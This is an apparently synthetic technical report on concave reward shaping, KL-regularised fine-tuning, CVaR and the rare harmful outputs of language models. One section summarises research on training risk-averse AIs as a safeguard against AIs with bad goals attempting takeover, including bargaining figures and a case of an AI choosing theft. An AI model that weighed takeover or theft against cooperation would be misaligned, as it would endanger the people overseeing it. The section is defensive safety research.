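# Concave reward shaping and the rare harmful outputs of language models

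## How language models are rewarded and what a rare harm is

When developers fine-tune a language model, a scoring model gives each response a number. In concave reward shaping, the developers pass that number through a curve before they train on it, so that differences among bad responses count for more and differences among very good ones count for less. Economists use curves of the same shape to describe people who dislike risk. The hope is that a model trained this way will produce fewer terrible responses. But users request billions of responses a day, and whether the terrible ones will be rare enough depends on how the training works.

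### From a prompt to a reward

A language model takes a text prompt and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. A program samples one token, appends it to the text, and repeats until the response is complete. For a fixed prompt x, the model therefore defines a probability distribution π(y|x) over whole responses y, which researchers call the policy. Because the program samples tokens, the same prompt can produce both acceptable and unacceptable responses.

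Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard way to improve a policy with human judgments. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied it to OpenAI's GPT-3 in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. About 40 contractors wrote sample answers, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. Contractors then ranked four to nine responses to the same prompt, and the team used these rankings to train a reward model, a second language model that outputs a single number r(x, y) for a prompt x and a response y. Finally, the policy produced new responses to about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the responses, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO made the higher-scoring ones more likely.

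RLHF is now one of several training stages. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes it alongside a newer kind of training that rewards verifiably correct answers in fields such as mathematics. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out that both use the same objective and differ only in the source of the reward.

The reward model's numbers have a definite but limited meaning. Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model of preference, which gives the probability that a person prefers response y₁ to y₂ as

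σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

When two responses' scores differ by 2, people should prefer the higher-scoring one about 88% of the time, rising to about 99% for a difference of 4.6. These predictions depend only on the difference, so adding 100 to the score of every response to a prompt doesn't change them. A score of zero therefore has no meaning until someone chooses a reference point for the scale.

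The scores also reflect the contractors' instructions. Ouyang and colleagues prioritized helpfulness during training, even when a user asked for something potentially harmful, and told labelers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluations. The overlap between harmful responses and low-reward responses therefore depends on the reward model.

### The policy that training aims at

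Fine-tuning does not simply maximise the average reward. It maximises the average reward minus a penalty:

(average of r(x, y) over responses y drawn from π) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here π_ref is the reference policy, the model before reinforcement learning. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over responses drawn from π. It is zero when the two policies are the same and grows as they differ more. β sets how strongly divergence from the reference is penalized.

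According to *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), the penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it preserves variety. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) showed that without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring response, however accurate the reward is. Such a policy would have no rare outputs, harmful or otherwise, but this is not a useful way to remove rare harms. Some recent methods for training on checkable answers drop the penalty to allow larger shifts, but *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) notes that the penalty is necessary for an optimum that does not degenerate.

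With the penalty in place, the best policy has an exact formula:

π⋆(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

The new probability of each response is its probability under the reference policy multiplied by exp(r/β), where r is the response's reward, and divided by Z(x), the sum of these products over all responses. Dividing by Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. High-reward responses become more likely than they were under the reference policy, and low-reward responses become less likely.

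*Exponential families from a single KL identity* (Dymetman, 2026) gives a short proof that π⋆ is the only policy that maximizes the objective. The proof rewrites the objective as β log Z(x) − β × KL(π ‖ π⋆). The first term is the same for every policy, and the KL divergence is zero when π = π⋆ and positive otherwise.

Suppose the reference policy gives a harmful response to some prompt once in 1,000 draws, and the reward model scores that response 4 points below all the others. With β = 1, the formula lowers the harmful response's probability by a factor of e⁴, to about one in 55,000. With β = 0.5, it lowers the probability by a factor of e⁸, to about one in 3 million. The probability stays above zero as long as the score gap is finite. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that as β shrinks toward zero, the policy concentrates on the highest-scoring of the responses that the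 reference policy could already produce.

So far, this section has described the target of training. PPO and similar algorithms only approximate that target, using the responses sampled during training. Korbak and colleagues therefore distinguish two ways fine-tuning can fail, both of which matter for rare harms: the target may not express what people want, or training may not reach the target.

### Why rankings do not settle the curve

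A concave curve u is an increasing function whose slope never rises, so lowering a reward reduces u by at least as much as raising it by the same amount increases u. For example, u(r) = log σ(r) is nearly a straight line far below zero and nearly flat far above it. Raising a response's reward from −4 to 0 increases u by 3.3, while raising it from 0 to 4 increases u by only 0.7.

Developers cannot determine from human rankings which curve to use, because any increasing transformation of the reward leaves the order of the responses unchanged, as Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) observe in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*. The Bradley-Terry model also fixes the size of the gaps between rewards, but a gap measures how reliably people prefer one response to another, not how much the choice matters. The gap between a tidy recipe and a garbled one can be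 the same size as the gap between a refusal and working instructions for a nerve agent, because nearly everyone prefers the first response in each pair.

Curves that preserve the same ranking of responses can still lead to many different optimal policies, because the closed-form solution exponentiates u(r) instead of r. *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2025) discards the size of the gaps between rewards. It replaces each response's reward with the share of the reference policy's responses to the same prompt that the response beats, then applies a transformation suited to the way people will use the model.

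A reward curve also needs a reference point. Adding a constant to all the rewards for one prompt does not change the uncurved solution, because Z(x) cancels it. Once the rewards are curved, the constant matters because it moves every response to a steeper or flatter part of the curve. Wang and colleagues therefore measure each reward relative to that of a reference response to the same prompt, such as a canned refusal.

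### Four places to apply caution

Caution here means giving bad outcomes more weight than a plain average would. A developer can apply this weighting within a single response, to a response's total score, across the responses to one prompt, or across prompts. Much of the disagreement over concave rewards comes from treating these four options as the same.

Developers often score a single response with separate reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness and add the scores, so a strength in one can offset a weakness in the other. Wang and colleagues give a case in which one response beats its reference 90% of the time on both qualities, while a rival beats its reference 99% of the time on one and only 45% on the other. Their raw scores add up to the same total. Applying the log-sigmoid curve to each score before adding, with β = 1, raises the balanced response's probability relative to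 its rival's by a factor of about 1.8. Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, likewise apply a curve to the harmlessness score before adding the helpfulness score. In both cases the curve determines how a response's faults weigh against its merits, and chance plays no part because the response is already written.

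The developer replaces r(x, y) with u(r(x, y)) for each sampled response before taking the average, which this report calls per-response shaping. A response's shaped score therefore doesn't depend on what else the policy might have produced. Caution about the total score would instead mean applying u after adding up the scores.

A risk measure applied to the responses to one prompt summarises their reward distribution in one number that gives more weight to low rewards. Conditional value at risk (CVaR), for example, is the average reward of the worst fraction α of outcomes. A response with a reward of −1 may be among the worst 1% for a good policy but above average for a poor one, so its weight depends on the policy's other responses as well as its own reward. The response tail is the set of low-probability, low-reward responses to a fixed prompt.

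Caution across prompts concerns the prompt tail, the small share of prompts on which the policy does worst. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) uses a moderation classifier to score one response to each of 700 harmful test prompts, and reports how the scores are distributed across prompts, up to the 99th percentile. Each score is the classifier's confidence about that single response, so the results show which prompts went badly but not how often the same prompt would go badly if it were tried again.

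Two imaginary models both have an average harm rate of 1% over the same 100 prompts. Model A gives a harmful response 1% of the time on every prompt. Model B always gives a harmful response on one prompt and never on the other 99. A tester who draws one response per prompt is certain to catch model B, but has a 37% chance of seeing no harm from model A, whose harm lies in the response tail of every prompt. Safety tests have mostly looked for bad prompts and drawn one or a few responses to each, according to *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026), so they are better at catching models like B than models like A.

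### Rare harms at scale

Suppose each response is harmful with probability p, and users draw N responses independently. All N are harmless with probability (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one harm is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

If the probability p of a harmful response is one in a million and a model gives N = one million responses, the expected number of harmful responses is Np = 1, and the chance of at least one is about 63%. The two figures differ because some batches of a million contain more than one harmful response and others contain none. Angell and colleagues equate them in a footnote, but this approximation holds only when Np is well below 1. At a billion responses, the expected number is 1,000, and the chance of having no harmful responses is practically zero.

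Testing at ordinary scale will almost always miss such a harm. If it occurs once in a million samples, a thousand samples have about one chance in a thousand of including it, and a tester needs about three million for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that evaluation sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries. Very low rates also occur in practice. For some queries, Angell and colleagues saw a harmful response only after 10,000 or more samples.

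The value of p varies across the prompts that real users send. For N prompts with one response each, Jones and colleagues write the chance of at least one harm as 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_N). Most of this chance can come from a few prompts with large p or from a great many with tiny p, so neither group can be used to estimate the other's contribution.

This report calls a policy tail-safe if its probability of producing a harmful output stays below a stated bound for stated prompts and a stated number of samples. The definition also requires a judgment of what counts as harmful, made separately from the reward. To keep the chance of any harm in a million independent responses to one prompt below 1%, the probability of harm in each response must be no more than about one in 100 million.

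If the reference policy produces the harm once in 1,000 draws, training has to cut its probability by a factor of 100,000 to reach one in 100 million. According to the closed-form solution, this requires a reward gap of about 11.5 × β between the harmful response and the rest. A steeper curve at the bottom or a smaller β can widen the gap relative to β.

There are three positions on how to reduce rare harmful outputs. The first is that applying a well-chosen concave curve to each response's reward is enough, because it penalizes the worst responses most. The second is that scoring responses one at a time can't be enough, and that training must apply a risk measure to the whole distribution of responses the policy could give. The third is that the choice between curve and risk measure matters less than it seems, because training samples harmful responses so rarely that either method has few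 examples to act on.

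## Curved utilities and weighted probabilities: two kinds of risk aversion

Two theories of choice under uncertainty explain why people turn down a fair bet. In expected utility theory, the source of the concave curve on each reward, people refuse because losing would lower their utility more than winning would raise it. Rank-dependent theory, the source of the risk measure over all the responses, instead attributes the refusal to people giving bad outcomes more weight than their probabilities.

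Both theories are about lotteries, which are lists of possible outcomes with a probability for each. A policy answering a fixed prompt is a lottery over rewards, and Z is the reward of a response sampled from that policy.

### Caution in the curve

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that anyone whose preferences between lotteries obey four axioms acts as if maximising the average of some utility function u:

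E[u(Z)] = p₁u(z₁) + p₂u(z₂) + …

Three of the axioms are that the person can compare any two lotteries, that their preferences are not circular, and that small enough changes in probability do not overturn a strict preference. The fourth, independence, is the controversial one. It requires that someone who prefers lottery A to lottery B also prefer a coin flip between A and C to a coin flip between B and C, whatever C is.

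In this theory, a person dislikes risk exactly when u is concave. Kenneth Arrow and John Pratt measured the dislike by how fast the slope of u falls relative to the slope itself, −u″/u′. For u(z) = −e^(−az), this measure equals a everywhere, so economists say that the curve has constant absolute risk aversion (CARA). *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with a = 0.01 per dollar. A coin flip between $100 and nothing is worth $50 on average, but a person with this curve finds it as good as a sure $38, which is called the lottery's certainty equivalent.

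The probabilities enter the formula unaltered. Rabin (2000), in *Diminishing Marginal Utility of Wealth Cannot Explain Risk Aversion*, points out that an expected-utility maximiser values a 10% chance of a prize at exactly twice a 5% chance of it, whatever the shape of u. Likewise, a harmful response with probability one in a million lowers expected utility by a millionth of the utility gap between it and a normal response. For it to count as much as a fault that occurs once in 1,000 responses, its utility gap has to be 1,000 times as large, and all of that difference has to come from the steepness of the curve at the bottom.

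### Caution in the weights

In 1982 John Quiggin proposed a theory in which people sort a lottery's outcomes from worst to best and give each one a weight that depends on its place in the order. Cautious people give the worst outcomes more weight than their probability. Yaari (1987), in *The Dual Theory of Choice under Risk*, studied the case in which this is the only source of caution and money itself has no curve at all. For payments between 0 and 1, the Experimental Economics Center (2006) gives the value of a lottery in Yaari's theory as

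V(Z) = ∫₀¹ f(P(Z > t)) dt,

where f is an increasing function from probabilities to weights. With f(p) = p, V is the plain average. With f(p) = p², V is the average of the worse of two independent draws from the lottery, so bad outcomes count for more.

The two kinds of risk aversion respond differently to the size of the stakes. The table gives the certainty equivalent of a coin flip between nothing and a prize.

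| Prize | Curved utility, a = 0.01 | Weighted probabilities, f(p) = p² |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | $0.50 | $0.25 |
| $100 | $38 | $25 |
| $10,000 | $69 | $2,500 |

A person with the curved utility is almost indifferent to risk when only a dollar is at stake, but would not give up a sure $70 for a coin flip on any prize, however large. Someone with the weighted probabilities values the coin flip at a quarter of the prize, whatever the size of the prize.

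Yaari reached this theory by changing the independence axiom. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's version applies to mixing probabilities, as when a coin decides which lottery a person gets. Yaari instead required independence for mixing payments, which means averaging two lotteries' payments rank by rank, the worst with the worst and the best with the best. Lara Buchak later combined a curved utility function with rank-dependent weights, and defended the combination as rational as well as descriptively accurate. In her view, a person may reasonably care about how a lottery's outcomes are spread out, which is not a property of any single outcome.

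### Independence and calibration

The best argument for expected utility is that its independence axiom looks hard to deny, and people who violate it seem to end up worse off. The axiom says that someone who prefers A to B should also prefer a coin flip between A and C to a coin flip between B and C. If the coin gives her C, the choice between A and B made no difference, and otherwise she gets A or B, and prefers A. Yet many people break the axiom in an experiment that Maurice Allais devised in 1953. Offered a sure $1 million or a lottery with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing, they take the sure million. Offered an 11% chance of $1 million or a 10% chance of $5 million, they take the chance of $5 million. The second pair of options is the first pair with an 89% chance of $1 million replaced by an 89% chance of nothing in each option. Under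 expected utility, that replacement cannot change the choice, because it lowers the expected utility of both options by the same amount.

Someone with these preferences can lose money for certain. Suppose they hold an 11% chance of $1 million and pay a small fee to exchange it for a 10% chance of $5 million. A first draw then determines whether they are in the 89% of cases in which neither option pays. If they are not, they can choose between a sure million and a 10-in-11 chance of $5 million, and many such people now prefer the sure million and pay a second fee to switch back. They then have what they would have had without trading, but have paid two fees. Defenders of rank-dependent theory reply that a person who makes a plan and keeps to it never pays the second fee.

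Rabin makes the best case against curvature as an account of human caution. Suppose a person, at any level of wealth, refuses a coin flip that would lose $10 or gain $11. If a concave u explains the refusal, the dollar at the top of this $21 range must be worth at most 10/11 as much as the dollar at the bottom. The person also refuses the bet when $21 richer, so the value of a dollar falls by the same factor again. After 42 such steps, or $882, a dollar is worth less than 2% of what it was worth at the start. The value of an unlimited gain is therefore finite, and a modest loss can outweigh it. Rabin proves that this person would refuse to risk $100 on a coin flip for any prize.

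Rabin's theorem applies even if the refusals stop above some level of wealth. Someone who refuses a coin flip between losing $100 and gaining $105 whenever their wealth is below $350,000 will, at $340,000, refuse to risk $4,000 for a gain of $635,670. Rabin concludes that something other than curvature makes people dislike small risks, and favours loss aversion, the tendency to mind losses from one's current position more than one welcomes gains. Economists have since derived implausible consequences from rank-dependent theories too, so the theorem counts against curvature more than it supports weighted probabilities. Some also reply that it is a problem only for versions of expected utility in which u applies to total wealth.

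Psychological implausibility is no objection to a concave reward, because the developer is choosing a curve rather than explaining anyone's behaviour, but the arithmetic still applies. A curve that bends noticeably over ordinary differences in score, and keeps bending at the same rate, becomes almost flat a short way up and extremely steep a short way down. The log-sigmoid curve avoids the extreme steepness because it straightens out far below zero, but this also makes it nearly risk-neutral among terrible responses.

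### Value at risk and CVaR

The risk measures now proposed for language models come from finance, where banks and insurers had a practical reason to study the worst outcomes. Finance texts usually define these measures for losses, so the signs below are reversed to suit rewards.

Value at risk at level α is the lowest reward that at least a fraction α of outcomes fall at or below, while CVaR averages the whole of the worst fraction α. Take ten equally likely responses with rewards −8, −2, 1, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5 and 5, whose plain average is 1.7, and let α be 15%. The response at −8 accounts for 10% and the response at −2 for the next 10%, so the value at risk is −2. The worst 15% consists of all of the first response and half of the second:

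CVaR = (0.10 × (−8) + 0.05 × (−2)) / 0.15 = −6.

*Value-at-Risk vs. Conditional Value-at-Risk in Risk Management and Optimization* (Sarykalin, Serraino and Uryasev, 2008) stresses splitting a single outcome in this way, because otherwise the measure would jump as α changed.

If the worst reward falls from −8 to −80, the value at risk remains −2, but CVaR falls to −54. A developer worried about catastrophic responses would want a measure that reflects this drop, if the −80 is accurate. Sarykalin and colleagues note that ignoring the extremes can be an advantage when they are poorly estimated, and that estimates of value at risk are statistically more stable than those of CVaR.

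Philippe Artzner and co-authors proposed a set of axioms for a sensible risk measure, which they called coherence. For rewards, the axioms come to this:

- Adding a sure amount c to every outcome raises the measure by c.
- Multiplying every outcome by a positive number multiplies the measure by the same number.
- A lottery that does at least as well in every case never scores lower.
- The measure of two lotteries held together is at least the sum of their separate measures, so that diversification never counts as a harm.

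CVaR satisfies all four conditions, and value at risk fails the last. Suppose two independent investments each have a 4% chance of losing 100 and otherwise no gain or loss, and let α be 5%. Each has a value at risk of zero, because its chance of a loss is below 5%. Together they have a 7.8% chance of at least one loss, so their combined value at risk is −100. CVaR is −80 for each investment and about −103 for the pair, which is better than the sum of the two separate values, −160.

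CVaR also belongs to the rank-dependent family. It gives every outcome in the worst fraction α a weight of 1/α times its probability, and gives the rest no weight. Within that tail, rarer outcomes still get less weight. At α = 1%, a harmful response with probability one in a million gets 100 times its weight in a plain average, but that is still only one in 10,000. A utility curve that makes the harm 100 times as bad would give it the same influence. To make CVaR depend on that response alone, a developer would have to set α at one in a million or lower.

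### The threshold formula and mixtures of policies

To calculate CVaR from its definition, one must first find which outcomes belong to the tail. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, found a formula that does both jobs at once. For rewards it reads

CVaR_α(Z) = max over η of { η − E[(η − Z)₊] / α },

where (η − Z)₊ is the amount by which the reward falls short of the threshold η, or zero if it doesn't. Raising η by a small amount adds that amount to the first term. It also increases the shortfall of every outcome below η, which costs the same amount times P(Z < η)/α. Raising η therefore pays as long as less than a fraction α of outcomes lie below it, and the best η is the value at risk. In the example with ten responses, η = −5 gives −7, η = −2 gives −6 and η = 1 gives −7. The maximum is −6, as before.

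For any fixed η, the expression in braces is the ordinary average of a concave curve with slope 1/α below η and slope zero above it. Methods that train on CVaR use this fact. But the best η depends on the whole distribution, which changes what happens when we mix two policies.

Suppose that a developer uses policy A with probability λ and policy B otherwise. Write g_A(η) and g_B(η) for the expression in braces under each policy. Since averages are linear in probabilities, the expression for the mixture is λg_A(η) + (1 − λ)g_B(η). The mixture has to use one η for both parts, while A and B on their own can each use their best. So

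CVaR(mixture) ≤ λ × CVaR(A) + (1 − λ) × CVaR(B).

If policy A always earns a reward of 10 and policy B always earns 0, their CVaRs are 10 and 0. An even mixture of the two has a CVaR of 0 for any α up to 50%, below the average of their CVaRs, which is 5. The mixture's expected utility is the average of the two policies' expected utilities for any utility curve.

CVaR also breaks independence. Suppose α is 10%, policy A always earns 5 and policy B always earns 1. CVaR ranks A above B. But if each is mixed half and half with a policy that always earns −5, the worst 10% of outcomes in both mixtures is all −5s, so CVaR ranks the mixtures equal. A developer training on CVaR would have no reason to prefer the mixture with A until the −5s made up less than 10% of outcomes.

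The certainty equivalent under any concave u also satisfies the inequality for mixtures, because the inverse of u, which converts average utility back into a sure reward, is convex. The inequality therefore doesn't by itself show that a measure lies outside expected utility. CVaR differs from expected utility because its ranking of two policies can change, or become a tie, when both are mixed with the same third policy.

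### The exponential criterion

One measure can be written either with a curve or with altered probabilities. Ronald Howard and James Matheson introduced it into the theory of sequential decisions in 1972, and researchers now call it the entropic criterion:

J_a(Z) = −(1/a) × ln E[e^(−aZ)].

J_a is the certainty equivalent under the earlier CARA curve, so a person who maximises it obeys all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. When a is small, J_a is close to the average reward minus a/2 times the variance. As a grows, J_a approaches the worst possible reward.

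The same number is the answer to a different problem:

J_a(Z) = min over Q of { E_Q[Z] + (1/a) × KL(Q ‖ P) }.

Here P is the lottery's true distribution, and an imagined opponent replaces it with a worse distribution Q, subject to a penalty that grows with the KL divergence between them. For the coin flip between $100 and nothing with a = 0.01, the opponent raises the probability of getting nothing from 50% to about 73%. This lowers the average prize to about $27, and the penalty adds back about $11, which gives the same $38.

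The opponent's best choice multiplies each outcome's probability by e^(−aZ) and rescales. Fine-tuning with a KL penalty does the same with e^(r/β), but in the opposite direction. The extra weight on a bad outcome depends on how bad it is and not on its rank, which is why the entropic criterion satisfies independence and CVaR does not. A developer can therefore sometimes get exactly the same result from a risk-averse criterion on the whole distribution as from a fixed utility curve, at least when the only task is to rank policies on one prompt.

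### An AI that prefers safe bets

Researchers also call an AI risk-averse when it chooses the safer option in gambles over money, computing power or other resources. The uncertainty in these gambles comes from the outside world, not from randomness in sampling the AI's own responses.

*Risk-Averse AIs* (Thornley and MacAskill, 2026) proposes training for this property as a defence against AIs with bad goals. If such an AI is risk-neutral and has a 50% chance of taking over the universe, humans would have to offer it more than half the universe to buy its cooperation. Suppose instead that it has a CARA curve over dollars with a = 0.01, and thinks there is a 51% chance that humans will keep their promise to pay. An offer of about $394 is then enough, however much a successful takeover would bring. The training is meant to produce the extreme caution at high stakes that Rabin found absurd in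 people.

Thornley and MacAskill prefer CARA to other kinds of risk aversion partly because a CARA agent makes the same choices whether it is rich or poor, so trainers can reward the right choice without knowing how wealthy the AI thinks it is. They also argue that a sophisticated AI would have less reason to abandon CARA than rank-dependent preferences, which violate independence and leave an agent open to exploitation. Too much risk aversion is also dangerous, because a more risk-averse AI might steal $10 with a 99% chance of success instead of cooperating for a 51% chance of $394. The scheme also doesn't protect against an AI that is nearly certain it could take over.

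Developers can only afford to train on small gambles, so the proposal depends on whether the caution carries over to enormous ones. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, on gambles with prizes of up to $100, then tested it on prizes up to 98 orders of magnitude larger. Before training, the model chose the safe "Cooperate" option in about 2% of these situations. The rate rose to about 70% after supervised fine-tuning on worked answers, and to 52% after direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers. The abstract posted by the machine-learning conference ICML gives 65% and 46%. Zhang and colleagues consider the result encouraging but too inconsistent for a reliable failsafe.

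In a follow-up, Dhoot and colleagues trained four newer models on a written description of a risk-averse character, without showing them the test's format. They then changed the form of the questions, for example by replacing numerical probabilities with words such as "likely". On these variants, the best character-trained versions of two Qwen models made the intended choice 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46% to 57% for versions trained on worked gambles or preference pairs. On two Gemma models, those older methods did as well or better, and the larger character-trained Gemma was too cautious on every question close to the point of indifference. How cautious a model becomes therefore depends heavily on the model and the training method.

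Ordinary training also shifts these preferences, though not in one direction. *AI as Decision-Maker* (Ouyang, Yun and Zheng, 2025) found that tuning 50 models for harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty made them more risk-averse. *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) found that newer models are mostly closer to risk-neutral than older ones, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 as an exception. The paper also warns that a model which refuses a gamble may dislike the risk itself or may place little extra value on a larger prize, and its test of even-odds gambles cannot distinguish between the two.

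Mikaelson and colleagues asked the models each question 50 times, which shows how much the answers vary between samples. For a gamble worth 10 tokens on average, the certainty equivalent had a standard deviation of 0.31 tokens for Claude Opus 5 and less than 0.04 for three other frontier models. Fifty samples are enough to measure a typical preference but too few to measure how often a model makes a rare choice.

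A policy's preference for safe bets thus shows in only some of its responses, and it does not directly affect harms that involve no gamble. A model can decline every risky investment and still, once in 100,000 samples, give a user instructions for making a poison.

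## The case for a concave reward

Fine-tuning affects how likely a model is to produce a poison recipe only through the recipe's reward. If such a response remains too likely after training, a developer can lower its reward, and a concave curve lowers the reward of every badly scored response at once. In the closed-form solution, this has a much larger effect than the rarity of the response would suggest.

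### The curve in the closed-form solution

When the developer replaces r with u(r), the best policy becomes

π⋆(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(u(r(x, y))/β) / Z(x).

Dividing this formula for a harmful response h by the same formula for an ordinary response o cancels Z(x) and leaves

π⋆(h)/π⋆(o) = (π_ref(h)/π_ref(o)) × exp(−(u(r_o) − u(r_h))/β).

Training therefore multiplies the odds of harm by exp(−gap/β), where the gap is the difference in utility between the two responses, so doubling the gap squares this factor.

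The factor doesn't depend on how rare the harmful response was to begin with. A rare response contributes little to the average, but the penalty for removing it is also small. If a policy drops a response that had probability p and rescales the rest, its KL divergence from the reference policy is −log(1 − p), which is close to p when p is small. The benefit of removing the harm and the penalty for removing it are both proportional to p, so p cancels and only the size of the gap relative to β matters. The complaint that expected utility neglects rare events is therefore a weak objection to the target of training, though it may still apply to the sampling that training relies on.

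The KL penalty is also the only reason that a curve on the total reward changes the optimal policy. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) notes that two rewards that rank all responses the same way have the same optimum without the penalty, but generally not with it. Without the penalty, the optimal policy would always give the top-scoring response, and no increasing curve changes which response that is. The penalty limits how far the policy moves from the reference, and the spacing of the rewards determines where it moves.

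There is no particular reason to think the raw reward's values are spaced correctly. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) treats the choice of reward as a game in which the designer moves first and the policy responds. Under a KL penalty, the best reward has a threshold structure and differs from the reward learned from human preferences. An approximation of this best reward, applied while the model generates text, won or tied 66% of comparisons with other methods, as judged by GPT-4.

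### Three responses to one prompt

Suppose the reference policy can answer a prompt in three ways. It gives a harmful response 1% of the time (reward −4), an ordinary one 89% of the time (reward 0) and an excellent one 10% of the time (reward 2). The table shows the optimal policy under the raw reward and two concave curves. The log-sigmoid curve is log σ(r). The Inada curve is 2r when r is below zero and log(1 + r) otherwise, so it turns the rewards −4, 0 and 2 into −8, 0 and 1.10.

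| Reward used in training | β | KL from reference | Harmful | Excellent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 1 | 0.42 | 0.011% | 45% |
| Raw | 1.8 | 0.10 | 0.09% | 25% |
| Log-sigmoid | 1 | 0.03 | 0.034% | 17% |
| Log-sigmoid | 0.52 | 0.10 | 0.0013% | 25% |
| Inada | 1 | 0.10 | 0.0003% | 25% |

The last row can be reproduced by multiplying each reference probability by exp(u/β) and dividing by the sum of the products. The products are 0.01 × e^(−8) = 0.0000034 for the harmful response, 0.89 for the ordinary one and 0.10 × 3 = 0.30 for the excellent one. They add up to 1.19, so the probability of the harmful response is 0.0000034 / 1.19, or about 0.0003%.

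The rows to compare are those with the same KL divergence, because applying a curve to the reward changes its scale and makes equal β a poor basis for comparison. Doubling every reward while keeping β fixed, for example, gives the same policy as halving β with the original rewards, so it could lower the reported harm without changing the reward's shape. The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved, regardless of the reward's units.

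At a KL of 0.10 from the reference, the raw-reward and Inada-curve policies both give an excellent response 25% of the time, but the raw-reward policy gives harmful responses about 320 times as often. No policy at that KL has a higher average reward than the raw-reward policy, but the difference is small, at 0.506 against 0.504 for the Inada-curve policy. To match the Inada-curve policy's harm rate, the raw reward would need β = 0.59 and a KL of 1.27, about twelve times as far from the reference.

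Both halves of the Inada curve help reduce harm. If the curve kept the logarithm at the top but had the raw reward's slope of 1 at the bottom, 0.015% harm would remain at almost the same KL. The logarithm therefore accounts for a sixfold improvement over the raw reward, and doubling the bottom slope reduces harm by a further factor of e⁴, or about 55. A bottom slope of about 3.4 would reduce harm to one in 100 million, and the KL would still round to 0.10, because completely removing a response with 1% probability never adds more than about 0.01 to the KL.

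The main argument for per-response shaping is that for any bound a developer sets on the probability of harm, some concave curve will meet it, as long as harmful responses reliably score below acceptable ones and training reaches its target.

### The log-sigmoid transformation

The example chose its curves by hand. Wang and colleagues derived theirs from a goal, which was to imitate the reference policy with everything but its good responses filtered out. By Bayes' rule, the filtered policy gives each response a probability proportional to

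π_ref(y|x) × P(good | x, y).

Raising P(good | x, y) to the power 1/β lets the developer choose how strict the filter is. The closed-form solution multiplies π_ref by exp(u/β), so it matches the filtered policy when u = log P(good | x, y).

It remains to define "good". Wang and colleagues call a response good if a person would prefer it to a chosen reference response with reward r_ref. Under the Bradley-Terry model the probability of that preference is σ(r − r_ref), and so

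u(r) = log σ(r − r_ref).

The derivation also justifies adding the transformed rewards. Suppose that, for a given prompt and response, judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness are independent. The probability that the response is good on both counts is then the product of the two probabilities, and the logarithm of a product is a sum. Adding the two transformed rewards therefore scores a response by the log-probability that it is both helpful and harmless. The balanced response that beat its references 90% of the time on both qualities has a joint probability of 0.81, while its lopsided rival has 0.99 × 0.45, or about 0.45, so the balanced response is 1.8 times as likely to be good on both counts. Independence is a strong assumption, since a person who finds an answer dangerous may be less willing to call it helpful. Wang and colleagues need it because separate reward models carry no information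 about how the judgments interact.

The log-sigmoid curve has slope σ(r_ref − r), which approaches the raw reward's slope of 1 far below the reference but never exceeds it, so the curve does not work by punishing bad responses harder. At β = 1 in the table, it leaves three times as much harm as the raw reward.

The log-sigmoid curve reduces harm by shrinking reward differences at the top of the scale. Suppose people prefer one response to the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9% of the time. With β = 1, the raw reward multiplies the odds of the second against the first by 10, while the log-sigmoid curve multiplies them by only 1.01. Shrinking such differences keeps the policy closer to the reference, so the developer can lower β until the KL is back where it was. A lower β increases the effect of every remaining gap, including the one between harmful and ordinary responses. At a KL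 of 0.10, β is 0.52 for the log-sigmoid curve and 1.8 for the raw reward, and the curve leaves about 70 times less harm. In Wang and colleagues' harmlessness experiments, the lowest β was also smaller with the curve, at about 0.03 compared with 0.20 without it.

For those experiments they fine-tuned a small version of Google's PaLM 2 with PPO, using reward models trained on Anthropic's data on human judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness. The reference response for harmlessness was a canned refusal. For helpfulness, they used an estimate of the 85th percentile of the reference policy's rewards on the same prompt. They trained policies at many values of β and compared them at equal KL. Policies trained on the transformed reward scored better at every KL level, on helpfulness and harmlessness separately, under both a larger reward model and a prompted PaLM 2 model, neither of which had supplied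 the training reward.

When Wang and colleagues combined the two qualities, they counted a response as a success only if it beat the reference policy's median on both. The sum of transformed rewards again did better than the best weighted sum of raw rewards. It also did better without reinforcement learning, when they sampled up to 191 responses from the reference policy and kept the one with the highest combined score. Curving a single reward would not change which response this procedure picks, but curving each reward before adding them changes the order of the responses, and here that led to better picks.

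The reference point also mattered in practice. Applying the log-sigmoid to uncentred rewards gave lower helpfulness than using the raw reward, and centring without the log-sigmoid made no difference.

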